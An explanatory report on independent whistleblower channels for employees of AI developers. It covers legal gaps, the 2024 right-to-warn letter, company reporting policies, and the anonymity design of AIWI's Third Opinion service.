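# Independent organizations as whistleblower channels for employees of AI developers

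## Why an employee of an AI developer might need someone outside to tell

An independent whistleblower channel is an organization that hears concerns from people who work at a company and is not part of the company, the government or the press. A few nonprofits now offer one to people at the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Here, an insider is a current or former employee or contractor of an AI developer who knows something the public does not, and the recipient is the person or body who hears the insider's concern. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter that asked for an independent recipient, among other things.

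Most whistleblowers work for the organization they report. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which aims to help governments design a reporting program for AI, the whistleblower worked for the organization at fault in at least 90% of cases. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits expose 16.5%. These figures may not apply well to AI, because fraud is a crime and leaves financial records that someone can check, while the dangers that worry AI employees often break no law and leave no such records.

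### What insiders can see

Developers run their newest models inside the company before selling them, and they never sell some of them. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, including harmful ones that a public version would refuse. An internal system may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Outsiders learn about a public model from users' complaints, researchers' tests and news coverage, none of which exist for a model used only inside the company. The paper concludes that neither governments nor the public can reliably tell which such systems exist, what they can do or whether staff follow the stated safety rules.

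California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December. Both give officials a little information about how developers use their own models internally, by requiring regular summaries of the risks. As Kwon and Casper read them, neither act gives officials the test data behind a summary or an independent way to check it. It also remains unclear which specific facts about internal models a developer should report, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

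Outsiders also lack much information about the models that do reach the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an index that scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they publish. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models and 31% for the steps they take to reduce those risks. When a company publishes the results of pre-release tests, it may not disclose how long an outside tester had with the model, who paid for the work, or what the tester agreed to keep confidential. Outsiders know even less about security. The report found it unclear whether leading developers take several known precautions to protect model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

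Those scores date from before SB 53, and companies may disclose more today. But a published safety policy is a promise about a company's internal conduct, and its employees are the ones who see whether the promise is kept. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, called whistleblowing probably the only way the public and regulators might find out whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards.

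### When nobody has clearly broken a law

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer in California learns, a week after the company released a new model, that another team skipped a safety test. The test measures how much the model helps someone break into computer networks, and the company's published safety policy calls for it before every release. Five people know the test was skipped, and the engineer has seen the empty results folder and a message that gives the release date as the reason.

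The engineer would have trouble saying whether this is illegal. Bommasani and colleagues described almost the same case in June 2025, noting that a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may clearly create a risk and still violate no existing law. California has since narrowed that gap with SB 53, which a large developer may breach if it departs from its published safety framework. The act also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch give the threshold as a foreseeable and material risk that a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, and the act covers only harms caused in particular ways. The engineer cannot say whether the danger meets that threshold, because the team skipped the test that might have shown it.

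A company can also test a model and ignore the results. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a developer whose evaluators find that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. Writing before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold thought a creative prosecutor might succeed with a charge after a disaster, but said it was highly uncertain whether the conduct was illegal. The damage in their example is also far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

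This uncertainty matters to the insider because many American whistleblower laws protect only reports of a violation of law. Ganz and Koch count only a few states that use the broader standard of a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety". An engineer who is unsure whether the company broke a rule therefore does not know whether the law will protect her.

### What it can cost to speak

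The most obvious risk is that she loses her job. Section 2922 of the state's Labor Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*) lets either side end a job of no fixed term at will, on notice to the other, so the company needs no reason to dismiss her. Anti-retaliation protection forbids an employer to punish someone for a protected report, but to use it she would have to sue or complain to an agency after the punishment, and then wait. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that federal investigators took nearly four years over the case of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing. A company can also punish people in ways that are harder to prove than a dismissal. In an anonymous survey that the paper quotes, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

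She has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement. Technology companies often draft these so broadly that they cover nearly everything an employee learns at work, and some add a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. For a time, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing one and keeping the equity they had already earned. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these contracts against a genuine whistleblower, but LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that they can still deter people, since few want to go to court to find out. Another employee in the survey believed that going to the government at all would have breached the confidentiality agreements. An employee can also face a lawsuit or even a criminal charge for wrongfully disclosing a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that a company takes reasonable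 steps to keep secret.

AI developers also pay employees much of their compensation in equity, meaning shares or rights that resemble shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it, or about $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Equity usually vests, meaning that employees come to own it in installments over several years, and those who leave normally lose whatever has not vested. Vested shares in a private company can also be hard to turn into cash, because the company may restrict when and to whom holders can sell. Ganz and Koch think that American courts would probably let a wrongly dismissed employee recover lost equity, but most whistleblower statutes do not mention it.

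For an engineer from abroad, the right to stay in the country may depend on the job. Shen (2026), in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the rule for the H-1B visa, common in the technology industry, and for several similar visas. A worker who loses the job may remain for up to 60 consecutive days, or until the authorized stay runs out if that comes sooner, and the government can shorten or refuse the period in any individual case. This gives the worker time to find another employer willing to file a petition. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the grace period. Some workers would then be removable from the United States as soon as they no longer worked for the employer linked to their visa, according to de Guzman (2026), in *Trump Administration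 Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*. Shen's submission opposes the change on behalf of employers, who want to hire such people, and does not discuss whistleblowers. A whistleblower who loses status and has to leave the country may also find it difficult to bring a retaliation claim and see it through in court, according to Ganz and Koch.

### Four kinds of recipient

Wilson and colleagues sort recipients into three levels: the employer, government bodies, and the public, meaning everybody else. That puts a newspaper and a legal-aid lawyer in the same class, although an insider would go to them for quite different things. Splitting the last group gives the engineer four choices: the company, a government body, the press, or an independent recipient such as a nonprofit, a legal-aid group or an outside evaluator. An outside evaluator is an organization that tests or reviews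 a developer's models or safety practices, usually by agreement with the developer.

- The company can run the missing test the next day and withdraw the model if it fails, and she gives no secret away by asking; it cannot judge her complaint as a neutral party.
- A government body can investigate and, where a law applies, enforce it, and American law protects reports to government more readily than reports to other outsiders. It can do little where no law applies.
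- An independent recipient can help her work out how serious the omission is, find her a lawyer and talk through where to go next. It cannot order the company to do anything, and the law may not protect her for having told it.
- Public disclosure, which means giving the information to the press or publishing it herself, can reach customers, lawmakers and other researchers at once. She cannot take it back, and in the United States she can seldom count on legal protection for it.

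How useful the first two are to her depends on who handles her report. Transformer reported that OpenAI's internal whistleblowing channel ran through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. Ganz and Koch warn that a public agency without technical expertise in AI may respond weakly to a report. The engineer's report is technical, and whoever reads it has to understand what the test measures to see why its absence matters.

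A reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in the Transformer article that almost all of them tried an official channel and got nowhere before going to the press. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which people raised AI safety concerns anonymously through the press. Nobody knows what share of all concerns that is, since those a company settles internally rarely become known. One employee in the survey thought that approaching journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent and significant concern, but would prefer more direct and structured channels if they existed. An independent organization could be such a channel, though legislators have been slow to treat it as one. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced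 in 2025, would protect reports to the government and within the company, but Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover disclosures to watchdog groups or the media.

### Anonymous and confidential reports

Whichever recipient she picks, the engineer has to decide whether to give her name. In a confidential report, the recipient knows who she is and promises not to reveal it, while in an anonymous report even the recipient does not know. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* notes that people often confuse the two. A recipient who knows the engineer can contact her to ask which test, which model and who decided. With an anonymous report that is usually impossible unless the channel lets the two sides exchange messages without names, so a vague first report may go no further.

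A whistleblower can be identified even if everyone keeps their promise of confidentiality. The more people learn of a report, the more likely it is that someone will recognize its source from the content. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* says recipients should explain this risk honestly, without frightening people off. Anonymous reports carry the same risk, and Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* says anonymity is hard to maintain when only a few people know the facts. Here, five people know about the skipped test, so if the company receives a precise question about it, a manager can quickly list the suspects.

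So the engineer needs protection from being identified, which depends on how the channel works and how careful its operators are. She also needs protection from retaliation if the company identifies her, or thinks it has, and that comes from the law. Reporting anonymously can weaken this legal protection. Under the standard of proof that Ganz and Koch recommend, an employee who claims retaliation must first show that her report contributed to what the employer did to her. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. If she reported anonymously and kept no record, she may struggle at the first step because no document connects her to the report. Transparency International holds that people who reported anonymously should have full protection if someone later identifies them without their consent. Even where the law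 provides this, she still has to prove that the report was hers.

The engineer must also decide whether to believe a channel's claim that it is anonymous. A web form can record the network address of whoever fills it in, and she cannot inspect the recipient's servers to see whether it does. The 2024 letter called for a "verifiably anonymous" process, so that an insider could check the anonymity instead of trusting a promise.

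## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and how the companies answered it

The letter grew out of a dispute over what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to The Information, the company was criticized in May 2024 for requiring them to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Under such terms, an engineer whose colleagues skipped a safety test could not even say, after leaving, that she thought the company was careless.

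Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the agreement. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. He first made his refusal public on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who work on AI safety. AIWI also repeats a claim from the forum that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees and that only five were publicly confirmed as released, but a forum post is weak evidence for those numbers.

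OpenAI backed down within weeks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that by early June, after the news site Vox had reported on the contracts, the company had said it was removing some of the more onerous language. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) links the change to the media coverage and notes that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

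Other contract terms may also have kept employees from going to regulators. In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers took a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Their letter to the SEC's chairman was dated July 1, according to HRKatha, and Luskin (2024) announced the complaint on July 13 in a press release from the law firm KKC. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged, among other things, that workers could have faced penalties for taking concerns to federal regulators and that the contracts made them give up their right to a whistleblower's reward. Transformer reported that OpenAI said it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. If the whistleblowers read the contracts correctly, employees could safely raise concerns only with the company itself.

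Members of Congress took up both complaints. On August 1, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he feared that the agreements were stifling legally protected reports. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025.

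### What the letter asked for

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues published their demands in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on June 4, after the dispute over the exit agreements and before the SEC complaint. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). Seven signed by name, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee among them. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known scientists in the field, endorsed the letter.

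The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the various risks are. In 2024 the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories did not believe that special corporate structures, such as OpenAI's nonprofit board, would overcome those reasons. Current and former employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

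They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. The company will facilitate a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with its board, with regulators and with "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
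3. The company will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns with the public or with any of those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreements. The second introduced the demand for an independent recipient, but it is vague. The signatories named no organization and gave no rule for choosing one. Since the company would facilitate the process, it might also pick the organization, and it would have an interest in picking an undemanding one. The signatories also didn't explain whether the organization would investigate reports or only give advice, whether the company would have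 to respond to it, or how an employee could check that the process was anonymous.

The third and fourth principles cover different kinds of disclosure. Under the third, the engineer could tell a reporter that commercial pressure was weakening safety tests at her company. If she named the model and the missing test, she would probably be sharing confidential information and would need the fourth principle's protection.

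That protection was conditional. The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process, once there is an adequate one that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organization. Until then, they wrote, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". On this reading, a company hotline alone could never be a reason for employees to keep their concerns from the public, however well the company ran it, because it would reach only one of the three recipients. A company that wanted its employees not to go to the press would therefore have a reason to help set up an independent recipient. But the signatories did not settle who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and an employee who wanted to go public would probably disagree with her employer about that.

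OpenAI answered on the day the letter came out. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), it agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2026) dates the hotline to April 2024, two months before the letter, so OpenAI employees could already report anonymously inside the company when the signatories asked for an independent recipient. Kokotajlo said in his own statement, quoted in The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024), that he left because he had lost hope that OpenAI would act responsibly.

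### The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to publish its internal policy on raising concerns. Anthropic followed in December 2025, and OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. The table compares the three policies. It draws on the text of both OpenAI policies (OpenAI, 2024; OpenAI, 2026), AIWI's review of Anthropic's policy, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), and the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers.

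| | OpenAI, October 2024 | Anthropic, December 2025 | OpenAI, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Managers, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | The Compliance team, which manages the Integrity Line; for misconduct also managers, human resources, Legal or Security |
| Outside vendor for the hotline | Yes | Yes, Navex | Yes |
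| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome figures published | No | No | No |
| Independent recipient named | None | None in AIWI's review or the index | None |

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, the handling of a concern depended on how the employee described it. The company promised to investigate alleged misconduct, including breaches of its AI safety policy, and to send some types of cases to its board's Audit Committee. It referred concerns about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for them. If the engineer had worked at OpenAI, she could have expected an investigation after reporting a breach of the safety policy, but an objection to the release might have gone to the people who approved it.

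In the 2026 version of the policy, OpenAI made AI safety concerns a separate category. Its examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety policy. The Compliance team reviews such a report with subject-matter experts and can pass it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the right people made the decision with enough information, and take no further action. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The policy's targets of two business days for acknowledging a report and 30 days for an update appear in the procedure for misconduct. If someone reports a safety concern anonymously, Compliance tells them when the review has ended.

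In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the revision at least partly met eight of its thirteen recommendations on the old text. OpenAI had told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the recommendations arrived, so they may have had little effect on it. AIWI found that the revised policy still had no way to appeal an outcome and no commitment to give the board regular figures on reports. Only employees in the European Union have a written promise that OpenAI will ask for their consent before disclosing their identity.

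Anthropic's policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published commitments on testing and safeguarding its models, and leaves other violations of law to policies that Anthropic had not published. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote. An officer who knows the safety policy well can quickly see why a missing test matters, but a serious breach may reflect badly on the officer's own work. AIWI credited Anthropic with publishing the policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, and with promising to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews. The company had earlier informally shared with METR, an outside evaluator, some information about how its channel was used.

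None of these channels is verifiably anonymous in the sense the 2024 letter intended. OpenAI tells employees that it cannot access metadata that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. Using an outside vendor makes this more believable, because the web form is on a server OpenAI does not run. But the vendor works for OpenAI, and employees still have to trust both companies.

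OpenAI's 2026 policy allows employees to report to an "outside authority" without telling the company first, and promises not to retaliate. It defines these authorities as government bodies, including regulators, the police and Congress. A nonprofit or an outside evaluator counts only if a law authorizes it to receive reports. The policy also lists unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct that employees should report, so an engineer who gave a nonprofit the details of a skipped test could be reported herself. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026).

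Civil society organizations appear once, in the appendix for the European Union. There, OpenAI treats reporting to them as public disclosure, like going to the media, and warns that the law protects such disclosure only in limited circumstances.

Anthropic's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute gave it full marks for protecting employees who report AI risks to external safety bodies and regulators, and gave OpenAI none. But a single item in the index covers both kinds of recipient, so readers can't tell from the score whether a nonprofit would qualify. AIWI noticed that Anthropic's research partners and evaluation organizations seem able to report concerns through the company's channel, but that would not let Anthropic's employees report to those organizations.

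### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral

When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, none of these four companies had published a full whistleblowing policy, though all had made some public statement about how employees can raise concerns.

- Google DeepMind relies on Google's code of conduct, which lists several channels and forbids retaliation. Google described its arrangements more fully in its answers to the Institute's survey.
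- Meta has a whistleblower policy that its staff can read and the public cannot. It was also writing a procedure for AI risks, under which employees could report anonymously and every report would reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.
- xAI has stated that its employees have protections that let them go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.
- Mistral has stated that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel.

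The Institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7, xAI 1.0 and Mistral 0.5. However, the Institute gave OpenAI a zero for anonymous two-way messages, although OpenAI's policy expressly offers them. Google's score depends heavily on its survey answers, which employees cannot hold it to as they could a published policy.

Events at Google DeepMind a few months later suggest how much that can matter. Google had scored 9 out of 10 for making clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among staff at DeepMind's London laboratory over a contract clause that bars them from criticizing the company. Dozens of them had discussed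 the clause in a group set up for the purpose, according to *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Washington Post. It remained unclear whether Google could lawfully enforce the clause. Google replied that it does not enforce the clause after people leave and that new employees now sign different terms (*Google DeepMind*, Radar Digital, 2026). The researchers wanted Google to change the old contracts as well.

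Meta used a non-disparagement agreement to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, from promoting the critical book she had published about the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), Meta argued that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and so had to abide by it. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024.

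### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025, when OpenAI was still the only one of six large developers with a public whistleblowing policy, AIWI started a campaign called Publish Your Policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former employees of AI companies, legal experts and academics. AIWI asks for two levels of openness in the campaign's open call, *AI Companies*. At Level 1, a company publishes its policy in enough detail for outsiders to judge who receives reports, how investigations work and what protection employees get. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports received and resolved, the share that were anonymous, and how many of the people who made them have since left.

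AIWI argues that companies lose nothing by publishing their reporting procedures, since these contain no trade secrets. Manufacturers and banks already publish theirs, and of 70 Dutch companies examined in 2024, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Employees might benefit most from publication, because in AIWI's interviews many people at AI companies did not know about their employer's system or did not understand it. One former insider said their company automatically told managers when someone took part in training on how to report internally.

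One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that the letter came after AIWI had offered the company help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it privately. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

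Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign began, but the campaign may not have been the cause, because in the meantime California had passed SB 53, which requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. No company had reached Level 2 by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its index, including three Chinese developers, a zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. Without those figures, an employee cannot find out what happened to people who used the channel, even if her company's published policy forbids retaliation.

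### Why companies prefer to hear concerns first

OpenAI gives its reasons in the 2026 policy. It wants to learn of problems early, and it argues that people often need to know a great deal about the surrounding work to judge a safety concern. An outsider who hears about a missing test may not know that another team ran an equivalent one the week before. A colleague could find that out in an afternoon, and if there had been no such test, the company could delay the release the same day, which is faster than any outside recipient can act.

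Some evidence also suggests that internal reporting works. AIWI, which exists partly because it distrusts company channels, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Firms with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and a well-run firm might both encourage reports and avoid fines for other reasons. Most employees seem to prefer to start internally. Three-quarters of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2021 had first tried to raise the matter within their company.

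The other reason is secrecy. OpenAI distinguishes between raising a concern and revealing a trade secret. It forbids revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, partly because of its technology's implications for national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic later supported SB 53, which contains such protections.

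The main reply is that OpenAI's 2024 policy created a conflict of interest, because the legal team both received reports and defended the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, warns that company lawyers must act "in the best interest of the company, not the whistleblower", and have no duty to pass a complaint on to the government. A company may also claim legal privilege over its lawyers' discussions of a report, which would keep those discussions out of court. An employee who later sued for retaliation could struggle to find out what the company knew and when. AIWI found nothing in the 2026 policy that rules this out.

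Moving reports to Compliance reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. OpenAI still lists the legal team among those who handle possible violations, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of Legal, human resources and senior executives. The Security team also investigates some reports. In February 2026, according to an anonymous account that AIWI collected from the press, OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to find which employees had seen the leaked information. OpenAI may have good reasons to look for leaks, but employees may hesitate to trust a team with their reports if they know it also does this work.

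Critics of internal channels also point out that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involve people who reported internally first, but this figure overstates the danger. Most people report internally first, so most retaliation would fall on them even if internal reports were no riskier than others. An employer is also sure to know about an internal report, and it cannot easily punish someone for a report it does not know about. The figure does support AIWI's advice to speak to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern inside the company.

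A single case can be hard to judge even when the facts are public. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company denied any connection between her dismissal and these objections, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If the dismissal was retaliation, she would find that very hard to prove.

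The companies' worry about trade secrets is a stronger reason to stop employees from handing over documents than to stop them from talking to outsiders. An engineer can tell someone that her employer released a model without a test it had promised, and leave out how the model works. The 2024 signatories accepted that limit by excluding trade secrets from their third principle. In practice, she may not know which details her employer would call a trade secret, and she would have to decide before she could ask anyone outside the company.

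## Third Opinion: expert advice without disclosing secrets

Third Opinion is a free service through which people at AI developers can ask outside experts a question without giving their name, their employer's name or any confidential facts. It could help the engineer, who wants to know how serious the skipped test is but isn't sure which details she may reveal. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched it on December 12, 2024, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*. Whistleblower-Netzwerk, a German association that has supported whistleblowers since 2006, hosts AIWI as one of its projects.

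Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, former technology entrepreneurs, lead AIWI. They developed Third Opinion with one of the former OpenAI employees who spoke out in 2024. AIWI says it has no ties to any AI company or government. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, lists a grant for AIWI of between €220,001 and €230,000 in 2025 from the National Philanthropic Trust UK. The trust manages giving for other donors, so the original source of the money isn't clear from the entry.

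Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, could have used such a service in 2022. OpenAI had let him join about two dozen outsiders testing GPT-4 before its release. He found the model's safety measures trivially easy to get around, and nobody at the company would answer his questions. He described what he had seen to friends who worked on AI safety, and one of them suggested going to OpenAI's board. He did, and OpenAI removed him from the program because he had talked to outsiders. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 interview with Koch, Labenz says he might have gone to the press without his friends' advice. He is not a neutral judge of AIWI's work, because he has since donated to it and helped it raise money.

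### From a question to an answer

The engineer would start by writing a question that contains no secrets and no clues to who she is. The instructions in AIWI's *Third Opinion* suggest checking whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could tell where it came from. "My company skipped a hacking test before last week's release" would fail this check, but "When is it acceptable to release a model before finishing tests of its hacking ability?" might pass.

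The employee submits her question through a form that opens only over the Tor network, and receives a code for logging in again. AIWI doesn't collect email addresses, so it can't notify her when a reply arrives, and it asks people to check every day or two.

The staff then offer her a call over anonymous calling software, with her camera off and without her real name. They help her sharpen the question and discuss who could answer it. They need to know what type of organization she works for, but not which one, so that they can rule out experts with ties to that type. AIWI usually has no suitable expert on hand, so it recruits people for each question. The engineer can suggest names herself, and she can refuse to let anyone see the question unless she knows who they are.

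Experts see the question only after accepting terms that forbid them to share it or mention that it came through Third Opinion. They may let it inform their own research, and they must never advise anyone to break a contract. The staff pass the answers back through the same system and relay any follow-up questions. In AIWI's worked example, gathering the answers takes three weeks. AIWI does not guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right.

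The engineer can stop at any point. If she is still worried at the end, AIWI offers to connect her with lawyers, who can hear the confidential details under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity, or sooner if she asks.

AIWI says that Third Opinion is not a whistleblowing service. The staff do not collect evidence, investigate companies or take concerns to a regulator, and they do nothing with a question unless the person who sent it agrees. An employee who reveals nothing confidential gives her employer less reason to accuse her of breaking her contract, but nobody will act on the problem unless she does. However, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the association that hosts AIWI, writes in its annual report, *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, that whistleblowers can use the platform to submit reports for experts to examine. An employee who relied on that description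 might send the details that AIWI asks people to leave out.

Neither the annual report nor AIWI's own description of Third Opinion gives the number of people who have used it. Other organizations publish such figures. *2025* (2026), the annual summary of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers in many industries, reports 556 requests for help and direct support for 79 people. Technology and AI made up 11% of its cases, according to The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI*. Third Opinion's total may be much smaller, since Koch estimates that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems. A low number could mean that insiders have few worries, don't know about the service, or don't trust it. Even so, publishing a yearly count and the typical wait for an answer would help insiders decide whether to try it and would be unlikely to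 expose anyone.

### How Tor and GlobaLeaks hide the sender

Tor is a network of relays, mostly run by volunteers, that hides a visitor's network address, which an internet provider can usually match to a customer. The visitor's browser wraps each message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays, each of which removes one layer. Whoever runs the first relay can see the visitor's address, and whoever runs the last can see where the message is going, but neither can see both.

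Third Opinion's form is an onion service, a site reachable only through Tor. The engineer's browser and AIWI's server each build a chain of relays to a shared meeting point. Neither receives the other's IP address, so AIWI's staff could not record hers even if they wanted to.

Tor does not hide that she is using it. AIWI's *The AI insider’s OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* warns that an internet provider can see this unless she connects through a bridge, an entry relay that is not on the public list. On an office network, her employer could see it. Someone who can watch the traffic at both ends of the chain may also be able to match the two by their timing. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Securer Devices and Communication* says that Tor reduces the risk of tracking but "no protection is perfect".

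The form runs on GlobaLeaks, an open-source program that newsrooms and nonprofits use to receive anonymous reports. AIWI runs its own copy on dedicated servers in Germany and encrypts their disks. GlobaLeaks separately encrypts the messages in its database. Security specialists regularly test the program by trying to break into it, and insiders can read the test reports.

### What an insider can check

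Third Opinion's anonymity is closest to verifiable in how it hides the engineer's network address, because Tor runs on her own computer. She can download Tor Browser from the official site and check that the copy is genuine. An onion service's address contains the server's public key, so an impostor cannot answer in AIWI's place if she has copied the right address. She can also read GlobaLeaks' code or rely on specialists who have read it.

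However, she cannot tell whether AIWI's server is running that code. An operator could alter the program to keep a copy of every message without changing how the form looks. Some newer systems address this with remote attestation. A chip in the server signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and users compare this with the fingerprint of the published code. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* describes Confer, a chatbot whose users can check the running code if they have the expertise. They still have to trust the chip's maker. AIWI doesn't mention any such check for Third Opinion.

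She also has to trust AIWI's staff to delete her messages and tell nobody what they read. A court could order AIWI to hand over any conversation that still exists. The call adds another risk, because AI safety is a small field and someone might recognize her voice. AIWI's worked example presents the call as an offer, so she could presumably ask to use only written messages.

Third Opinion has to store messages because it carries on conversations for weeks with people whose addresses it doesn't know. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a tool in development at Harvard that sends a leak straight to a journalist's inbox, with no login and no storage on a server, so it would need no promise to delete messages.

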